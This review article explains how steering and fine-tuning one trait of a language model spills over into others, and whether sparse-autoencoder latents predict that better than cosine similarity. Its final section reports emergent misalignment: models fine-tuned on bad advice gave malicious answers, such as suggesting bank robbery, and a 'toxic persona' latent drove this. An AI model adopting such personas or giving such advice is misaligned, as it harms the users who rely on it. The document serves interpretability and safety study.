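# Do shared sparse-autoencoder latents predict which traits move when one trait is edited?

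## Trait edits, spillover and sparse autoencoders

Large language models have recognisable traits, such as warmth, bluntness or sarcasm. Developers often want to change one trait and leave the rest alone. A trait edit is a change to a model that aims to raise or lower one trait or value, but it often moves others too. The usual way to predict which other traits will move is to measure the cosine similarity between two traits' vectors inside the model. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into many smaller pieces, then checks which pieces the two traits share.

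### Activations and trait vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running total. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

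Layers pass information to later layers by adding to the stream, so an experimenter can change what later layers receive by adding something too. The individual numbers in the list have no meaning of their own, so researchers look for meaning in directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

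A trait vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a trait. For traits of character the common name is "persona vector". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, build theirs as a difference of means, which is the standard recipe. For the trait "evil" they write one prompt that draws the trait out and another that suppresses it, and let the model generate text under both. To a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, an evil answer is to take the cash and give back the wallet empty. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers throw out whatever fails either test. For the answers that remain they average the activations at one chosen layer over the tokens of the answer, and then over all answers of the same kind. The trait vector is

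v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the mean activation in answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the mean in answers under the opposite prompt. The subtraction cancels what both sets have in common, such as the topic of wallets or the fact that the text is in English. Ideally only the trait is left. In practice the difference may also contain anything that happened to go along with the trait in the sample, say shorter sentences or more swearing.

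The recipe has variants. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, make vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They take the activation at the last token of each prompt, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over an answer. Strictly speaking, a model therefore has a separate extraversion vector for every layer and every way of collecting the text.

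### Steering, fine-tuning and spillover

Steering edits a trait while the model runs, by adding a multiple of a vector to the activations at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should raise the trait and a negative α should lower it. Setting α to zero restores the original model, because steering doesn't change the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The appropriate size of α depends on the length of the activations, which differs between layers and between models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale v to length one and multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that a coefficient of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, so experimenters usually search first for a range of α in which the answers stay coherent.

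Fine-tuning changes the weights instead, by training the model further on new examples. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. Training changes the weights in whatever way makes the warmer replies more likely, so researchers don't choose a direction and can only measure afterwards how the activations have shifted.

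Spillover is a change in a trait that the edit did not target. For example, an April 2025 update meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective unintentionally made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them whatever the truth. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much weight on users' short-term feedback. The update was hardly a clean experiment, because it made several adjustments at once.

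Controlled studies edit one named trait, the source trait, and measure the change in others, the target traits. In the experiment of Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth is the source trait and sycophancy is one of the targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) do the same for 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, and call spillover a "side effect". They record the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each source trait and a column for each target trait. Each cell shows how much steering the source trait changes the target trait. A separate judge model scores the steered model's text for every behaviour, so spillover is measured in what the model writes, and a trait vector is at most indirect evidence of it.

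### Cosine similarity

Filling such a table takes a great many generated answers, so it is tempting to compare the vectors and skip the experiment. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and they point in almost the same direction. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. If b is (−3, −4), the cosine is −1, its lowest possible value. Doubling a to (6, 8) changes none of these cosines, because cosine doesn't depend on length.

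Moving the activations one unit along a also moves them along b by exactly the cosine. A high cosine therefore suggests that steering the source trait will raise the target trait, a value near zero that it will leave the target unchanged, and a negative value that it will lower it. Ong and colleagues describe the cosine as the check that earlier work commonly relied on, though it has proved a weak one. Even an accurate cosine reduces two vectors with thousands of entries to a single measure of how far they agree, without showing what they agree about.

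### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out what two trait vectors share, we need directions finer than whole traits. Single coordinates don't work because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so many concepts have to share the same coordinates. This is called superposition. Researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a model's activations to try to undo it. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which much of the literature calls a "feature".

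The work begins with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of strengths z, one for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent, and each row acts as a detector, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains. The row's dot product with h is large when h contains the pattern that row detects. The bias b_enc shifts the level at which each detector responds. There are normally many more detectors than dimensions in h. For example, the SAE that Courtis and Hu use has 32,768 latents for 4,096-dimensional activations.

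The symbol σ stands for the sparsity rule, which switches most latents off. The ReLU rule sets negative strengths to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. That alone would leave too many latents on, so the training adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that the penalty also shrinks the latents that ought to be strong. They prefer TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty and lets the experimenter fix the number of active latents. A third widely used rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, and the number of active latents varies from token to token. All three rules leave few latents active. For example, fewer than 60 are active at a time in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out to label in *Automatically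 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the survivors:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then sums the results and adds a constant vector b_dec. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ. Some difference always remains, and the dictionary does not capture any information in it.

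A two-dimensional example shows the purpose of the sparsity rule. The dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the detectors are the same three vectors, and the biases are zero. For the activation h = (1.2, 1.6), the detectors return 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back h exactly. With plain ReLU, all three detectors would stay on and the reconstruction would be twice as long as h, so training would have to find other detectors or biases. The activation is also the sum of 1.2 times the first direction and 1.6 times the second, but sparsity favors the single latent that covers the whole pattern. SAEs are used in the hope that such short descriptions tend to match concepts a person can name.

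Decoder directions are in the same space as trait vectors, so a researcher can steer with a single latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream. The researcher can also try to describe a trait vector as a mixture of latents.

### What it means to call a latent "toxic persona"

Training an SAE produces numbered latents without descriptions, so researchers label them afterwards, now mostly with the help of another language model. Paulo and colleagues run the SAE over ten million tokens of text and collect passages that activate a given latent. They show a labelling model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked and ask it for a description. To test the description, they give it to a model along with new passages and ask it to predict which ones activate the latent. Using only the excerpts with the strongest activations tends to produce a precise label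 that fits only the extreme cases, whereas sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful.

Later pipelines give the labelling model more information. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not, and asks what distinguishes the two groups. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) adds the tokens that the latent's decoder direction makes more or less likely to come next. It also asks for a confidence rating and allows the answer "Uninterpretable", so that the labelling model does not have to propose a pattern where there is none.

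In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" latent in an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o while studying why training on narrow bad advice can make a model malicious in general. They read the passages that activated it most, asked OpenAI's o3 model for an interpretation, and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to its decoder direction. The passages were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering with the latent made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comic villain. The name "toxic persona" is shorthand for these observations. More generally, a persona latent represents a kind of character or manner of speaking, rather than a topic like wallets or tax law.

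Labels on latents can be unreliable. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly register something in the input from latents that mainly influence the output, and a label drawn from activating passages describes only the input side. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that even a steering test may mislead if it uses only one strength, since a stronger push along the same direction can bring out a different manner of speaking. A wrong label doesn't affect a count of shared latents, because the count doesn't depend on labels. The distinction between input and output latents is a bigger problem, because if two traits share only latents that recognise a manner of speaking and do little to produce it, there is not much reason to expect that editing one will move the other.

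### The hypothesis

Suppose a "sarcasm" latent and a "chattiness" latent have decoder directions of length one at right angles to each other. Let the humour vector be sarcasm plus chattiness, and the disdain vector be sarcasm minus chattiness. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine predicts no spillover. Yet an edit that raises humour also raises sarcasm, and a judge might well grade the sarcastic answers as more disdainful. The list of latents shows that the two traits share sarcasm and have opposite signs on chattiness, while in the cosine these two contributions cancel. Real dictionaries are messier, partly because 32,768 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

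Courtis and Hu come close to the same idea when they ask how far some traits depend on the features associated with others, but they leave the question to further work. The hypothesis is that editing one trait should also move the traits that share its active latents, and that the list of shared latents should be a better guide than a single cosine to which traits will move.

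## How well cosine similarity predicts spillover

An overlap score is worth computing only if it predicts spillover better than cosine similarity does. Cosine similarity predicts spillover fairly well when the outcome is a one-word answer, but poorly when it is a judge's rating of whole replies. The largest test, by Ong and colleagues, uses judge ratings. Its cross-effect matrix covers 67 behaviours in three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

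### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Most of the 67 behaviours are working habits of an assistant, such as attaching citations, asking clarifying questions or making the smallest possible change to a piece of code. A few, like empathy and humour, are closer to character traits. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, then checked whether steering with it changed that behaviour. It did for 52 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the study as targets, since spillover can affect a behaviour even when there is no working vector for it.

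A change in a behaviour is visible only on prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear, so the experiment used six varied sets of 16 prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight.") to angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. For each source and prompt, the researchers steered at five strengths that kept the text coherent and sampled four answers at each strength. This gave 20 answers per prompt and source, or about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

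To get from scores to a matrix entry, take one source, one target and one prompt, plot the target's score against the steering strength α, and fit a straight line. The slope is the effect per unit of steering. The entry is the average slope over all prompts:

M_ij = (1/P) Σ_p β_ijp

Here i is the source, j the target, β_ijp the slope on prompt p, and P = 96 the number of prompts. Some sources can be steered much more strongly than others before the text becomes incoherent, so the researchers multiply each entry by the width of its source's usable range to make sizes comparable. The result is the total change in score from one end of the range to the other. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward minimal answers lowers the score for giving examples by 0.92 points, and steering toward clear explanations of policy raises the score for initiative by 1.09.

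After correction for the thousands of tests, between 33% and 50% of the source–target pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 spillovers per source. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the answers it rescored (rank correlation 0.93). Agreement with people is less certain, because one human rater, blind to the judge's scores, reached the study's agreement threshold on only four of fifteen behaviours.

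A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It runs from terse, minimal answers to initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Response length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the judge does not seem to be simply rewarding long replies. Still, a forecast could score fairly well just by identifying the vectors that make a model elaborate more.

### How much of the matrix the cosine explains

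Ong and colleagues tested cosine similarity by fitting a line that predicts M_ij from cos(v_i, v_j). They left out one behaviour at a time, along with its row and column, and predicted the missing entries. The held-out R² is the share of variance these predictions explain, and a useless predictor scores around zero or slightly below. Raw cosine similarity had a held-out R² of 0.06 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.01 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.19 on Qwen2.5-7B.

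They also tried several corrected versions of cosine similarity. Whitening rescales the activation space so that directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot count for less, which helps when all the steering vectors point in similar directions. It raised the two Gemma scores to 0.22 and 0.23, the best that any similarity measure reached, but raw cosine remained the best on Qwen. Another correction subtracts the component that the steering vectors most share. This raised the raw cosine score from 0.01 to 0.23 on Gemma-3-12B but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.03 on Qwen. An experimenter therefore has to measure a new model's spillover matrix to find out which version predicts it best, which makes the prediction unnecessary.

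Even these modest scores may depend on steering every behaviour at the same layer. In a smaller control with 26 sources, each behaviour had its own steering layer, and cosine similarity did not predict spillover. The control also used fewer prompts and shorter answers, so the difference in layers may not be the cause.

Safety researchers often compare a steering vector with the model's refusal direction and treat a low cosine similarity as a sign that steering won't weaken refusals. In the data of Ong and colleagues, the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative on all three models, and the confidence intervals rule out anything above +0.19. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with larger changes in the success rate of attacks for behaviours whose vectors correlate strongly with the refusal direction.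 The results may partly disagree because Ong and colleagues used a judge's rating of how strictly a model handles borderline questions, which doesn't measure how well it withstands a deliberate attack.

### One forecast for two directions

Part of the cosine's trouble is built into its definition. Swapping the two vectors leaves it unchanged:

cos(v_i, v_j) = cos(v_j, v_i)

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of trait A on trait B as of B on A. Measured spillover often differs between the two directions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18 to 26%, or 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen. They then applied a stricter test that both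 effects had to pass. All 39 pairs passed on Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 that had enough data on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 on Qwen.

The same argument applies to a count of shared latents, which is the same whichever trait is edited. The Jaccard index, which divides that count by the number of distinct latents in the two lists, is also symmetric. Dividing by the length of the source's list alone gives a different number for each direction, but both numbers have the same sign, so this score also fails on pairs whose effects have opposite signs in the two directions. To get such pairs right, a score needs different information about the source and the target.

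How much does symmetry cost? In an opposite-signed pair, any symmetric forecast gets exactly one of the two signs wrong. With 18 to 26% of such pairs, a perfect symmetric forecast would still have the wrong sign for 9 to 13% of the effects in question, which is not a great many. The loss in size can be worked out from the matrix. Let A be the square part of the matrix whose behaviours are all both sources and targets, and Aᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped. Then A = S + K, where

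S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and K = (A − Aᵀ)/2

The table S is symmetric, so the best a symmetric forecast can do is match it exactly. The remainder, K, holds 35 to 41% of the total squared size of the entries, and part of it is measurement noise. A symmetric forecast can therefore account for at most around 60% of the total, and the best cosine variant reached 23%. Symmetry explains only part of the cosine's failure, and a different symmetric score could do much better.

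The effects of fine-tuning may be even less symmetric than those of steering. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised each of 24 traits in three models by several methods and measured the effect on the other 23. They used the measured effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B. After supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, the forecasts had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the measured effects. After reinforcement learning with the judge's score for the trait as the reward, the correlation was 0.56. Training a model to be spiteful, for example, shifted its reasoning style far more than training its reasoning style shifted its spitefulness. This comparison uses no trait vectors, so a badly built vector can't explain the asymmetry.

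### A forecast that treats source and target differently

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that avoids the symmetry of cosine similarity. For the source, they keep the steering vector v_i, which the experimenter adds to the activations. For the target, they use a probe r_j, a linear model that estimates the judge's score for behaviour j from the activations in unsteered text. A probe can be fitted even for behaviours that no known vector can steer, because it only needs to detect the behaviour.

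The probe reads activations four or five layers after the steering layer, and the layers in between change whatever the experimenter added. The researchers approximate this change with a matrix W, the propagation map. They record activations at both layers on unsteered text and fit W by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, so that it predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is then a dot product:

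M̂_ij = ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩

W carries the steering vector forward to the later layer, where the probe measures how strongly it registers as the target behaviour. Spillover from A to B can differ from spillover from B to A, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own trait by 1. Steering A raises B by 0.5, and steering B lowers A by 0.5, although the cosine between the steering vectors is zero.

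Fitting the probes and the map takes 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while the matrix takes 128,000 steered ones. To score a forecast, the researchers hold out one source, rank its targets from largest predicted increase to largest predicted decrease, and compute the Spearman rank correlation with the measured ranking (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). They repeat this for every source and average the results, using only the 37 to 46 targets that the probes detect reliably.

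| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map, ⟨v_i, r_j⟩ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Propagation map and probe, ⟨W v_i, r_j⟩ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Target's average effect from other sources | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Effects copied from the most similar source | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
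| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The propagation map predicts spillover better than both kinds of cosine similarity here, but it is still far below the ceiling. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes. Even when the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activations, the correlations were only 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343.

The row for copied effects is partly evidence for the usefulness of cosine similarity. That method finds the already measured source whose steering vector has the highest cosine with the new source's, and copies its effects. It does better than the propagation map on all three models. This suggests that sources with similar vectors tend to have similar side effects, even though the cosine between a source and a target is a poor predictor of the source's effect on the target. However, copying requires an existing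 matrix of measured effects.

The gap also narrows when the task is only to predict whether a target will go up or down. Ong and colleagues checked the signs of the tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects. The propagation map was right in 68, 78 and 71% of cases on the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine was right in 66, 75 and 67% of cases in its own top tenth, and the differences from the map are statistically indistinguishable from zero. When an effect in cosine's top tenth was also one of the largest measured, cosine had the right sign about nine times in ten. A high cosine is therefore decent evidence about direction, but a low one is much weaker evidence that nothing will happen, since significant side effects appeared at every level of similarity in the smaller control.

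### The target sets most of the size

Some behaviours move no matter which one the experimenter steers. In the 67-behaviour matrix, the identity of the target alone explains 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, ignoring sign, while the identity of the source alone explains only 5 to 15%. Picking the five targets that other sources moved most therefore works fairly well for predicting the five that a new source will move most. Between 42 and 54% of those picks were among the largest effects, compared with 49 to 52% for copying from the most similar source and only 25 to 34% for the propagation map. Averaging over other sources does badly in the table above, which also scores direction, because a target that always moves a lot can go up under one source and down under another.

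Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. Hunter and colleagues forecast how editing trait A would affect trait B from drift, the average change in B across all the other edits to the same model. This forecast uses no information about A, yet its rank correlation with spillover from supervised fine-tuning was 0.58. The direction of the spillover was also partly predictable. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, drift pointed back toward the model as it was before assistant training, as if fine-tuning on almost anything undid some of that training. Even training on data chosen to express no particular trait moved the model in recognisable ways.

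Some traits move easily whichever trait is edited, and this movement has little to do with what two particular traits share. An overlap score that counts many shared latents for such traits would seem to predict spillover without measuring anything specific to the pair. A fair test has to compare the score's predictions with those from the target's average movement and from cosine similarity, or subtract that average first. The propagation map is a third, harder baseline for a score computed before any steering.

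### Where the cosine does better

The more favourable evidence comes from narrower experiments. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Nervous and Careless vectors have a cosine similarity of +0.601. Steering with the Nervous vector alone, at a coefficient of 2, raised the nervous score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the careless score from 2.8 to 18.2, as rated by a judge model from 0 to 100. The spillover was 15.4 points, or 18% of the main effect, in the direction the cosine predicts.

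Feng and colleagues describe the secondary effect as small and predictable. At a coefficient of 1, the Inventive vector raises carelessness by 0.7 points and the Nervous vector raises it by 7.7. Together they raise it by 8.4, the sum of the two. Inventive has little correlation with Careless, so the larger spillover comes from the vector with the higher cosine similarity to Careless.

However, the cosine greatly overestimated the size of the spillover. Adding the Careless vector with a coefficient of 1 raises the careless score from 2.8 to 83.8. If the two vectors are about equally long, a step of 2 along Nervous is also a step of about 1.2 along Careless. That should push the score above 80, but it reached only 18.2. The model can evidently be very careless, but most of the overlap between the vectors did not make it so. The test also covered only one pair, in one direction. The study lists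 cosines of +0.751 between Calm and Dependable and +0.635 between Outgoing and Careless, but it doesn't report the same test for them.

The best results for the cosine come from Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), who studied word meanings instead of traits in *Persona Perspectives*. They built 33 axes in Llama 3.1 8B from pairs of opposites, such as soft–hard and good–bad. They instructed the model to respond as an American liberal or as an American conservative. Then they steered along one axis while asking the model which end of another axis it associated with a given word, and measured how the odds of the two answers shifted. Across 1,056 ordered pairs of axes, the cosine correlated with spillover at 0.59 (35% of the variance) under the liberal instruction and 0.74 (55%) under the conservative one.

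The cosine does much better here than in the 67-behaviour study, and one likely reason is that few steps separate the steering from the outcome. Kozlowski and colleagues steer at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model, and measure the next word. They also build the target axis from the same kind of words that count as answers, so it works much like a probe for those words. A judge's rating of a long reply, by contrast, depends on hundreds of tokens, each of which the model chooses based on the earlier ones.

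The one-sentence instruction in their experiment also changes the cosines themselves. The cosine between the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes is +0.39 when the model responds as a liberal, with "liberal" on the side of "good", and −0.47 when it responds as a conservative. With no instruction it is close to zero. Cosines measured under the wrong political instruction predict spillover less well, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.57. If a developer measures trait vectors in the default assistant and then deploys it with a strong persona prompt, those vectors may be out of date, and a list of latents taken from them could be too.

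### Making trait vectors orthogonal

If overlap between vectors caused spillover, removing the overlap should remove the spillover. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried this with Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Their strictest method replaces the five vectors with five perpendicular ones that stay as close as possible to the originals:

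D′ = G^(−1/2) D

The rows of D are the original vectors at length one, and G = DDᵀ is the table of their cosines. Afterwards every cosine between two traits is below 10⁻⁸. The researchers then steered up and down with each vector, had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5, and subtracted the low score from the high one. These are the results for Llama, with the largest change in any other trait beside the change in the steered trait:

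| Steered trait | Own change, original | Largest other change, original | Own change, orthogonal | Largest other change, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
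| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The spillover shrinks a little for three traits, hardly changes for one and grows for another. By Bhandari and colleagues' measure, the new vectors keep 83 to 94% of the original signal, so their similar effects are perhaps unsurprising. But the cosine changed completely, and anyone relying on it would have predicted five independent controls.

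There is reason for caution about the size of these effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible change is 4, so changes of around 3 mean very strong steering. For openness, fluency also fell to about 4.4 when steering up and 2.8 when steering down, from 5.0 and 3.8 in the group's earlier work with untreated vectors. A judge may well rate clumsy text as less open, less conscientious and less agreeable, which would look like spillover between traits.

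Vectors that are nearly orthogonal without any adjustment can also interfere. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the highest cosine between the vectors for five agent traits was 0.086, yet the traits moved together. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), however, reports independent control of the Big Five. Its method trains the vectors one after another, so that each accounts for the shift caused by the earlier ones, and the resulting vectors are close to orthogonal. Its results may differ from those of Bhandari and colleagues because the method learns new vectors while the model is being steered, whereas they adjusted finished ones.

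Feng and colleagues also found near-independence for one pair. They held the Outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the Compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. With the orthogonal Llama vectors, by contrast, steering agreeableness moved extraversion by 2.4 points on the five-point scale. The two experiments used different models, judges and steering strengths, and extraversion in the first was already high before the Compassionate vector was added.

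## Toxic and sarcastic persona latents that recur across misbehaviours

The case for looking at latents is strongest when one narrow edit changes many behaviours. For example, when developers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one subject, the model starts to behave badly on other subjects too. A few latents for toxic or sarcastic characters become more active, whichever subject the advice was about.

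### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the control experiment that rules out the code itself as the cause. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. In trait-editing terms, the source trait is writing insecure code, and the malice on other subjects is spillover.

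Wang and colleagues found the same spillover from bad advice in eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested them on 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

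Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so the model is unlikely to have copied its malicious behaviour from the training signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has. The retrained o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning.

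### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues compared the model's latents before and after fine-tuning. Their SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token, and reads the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the 44 prompts through both versions of the model and computed the change in each latent's average activation:

Δ_k = z̄_k(after) − z̄_k(before)

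Here z̄_k is the strength of latent k, averaged over tokens and prompts. Latents are numbered by how much z̄_k rose on average across nine misaligned models, one for each advice subject and one for insecure code, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

A latent can rise during fine-tuning without causing misalignment, so Wang and colleagues tested the top 1,000 by steering the original GPT-4o with each one. They first used one fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and picked the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten latents with the largest effects at those strengths. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these latents made them less misaligned, which is further evidence that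 the latents have a causal role.

Ranked by how much they rose, the final ten latents are #10, #31, #55, #89, #249, #269, #274, #340, #401 and #573. The nine latents that rose most are not among them, but #573 is. The size of the rise helps narrow millions of latents to a thousand, but it is a poor guide to which of the thousand matter.

Latent #10, the toxic persona, has the strongest effect. It responds particularly to characters, which shows in its activation on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Some jailbreaks give the model a transgressive character to play, and others use a different trick, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. The peak activation of #10 separates the two kinds with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

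The next three latents all concern sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on sarcasm and satire in reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat transcripts, all three are most active on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Their decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates. A tally of shared latents would include sarcasm three times here and the toxic persona only once, although the toxic persona has the larger effect.

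### Why fine-tuning raises a persona latent

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters during pre-training, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Such a character makes bad advice more probable, so raising its latent is an easy way for the model to fit the training answers. Raising the latent also brings out the character's other habits.

They tested part of this explanation by steering the original model with #10 and measuring how well it then predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Raising #10 therefore reduces the training loss on incorrect advice, even if nothing else in the model changes.

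The same measurement comes close to a forecast, because it requires only the original model and the training data. Wang and colleagues used the change in prediction error under steering to tell incorrect datasets from correct ones. They report an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. But they already knew from earlier fine-tuning runs to use latent #10, which someone forecasting the side effects of an unfamiliar edit would not know.

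### When the toxic persona latent and the behaviour come apart

In every subject that Wang and colleagues tried, the rise in latent #10 separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Activations on a single prompt were enough to classify the models accurately. The latent worked well as a detector, but the researchers had selected it partly using the same models.

Latent #10's activation also rose before misalignment appeared. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The rise could serve as an early warning in an audit, but a forecast based on it at 5% would have predicted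 a change in behaviour that the test did not find.

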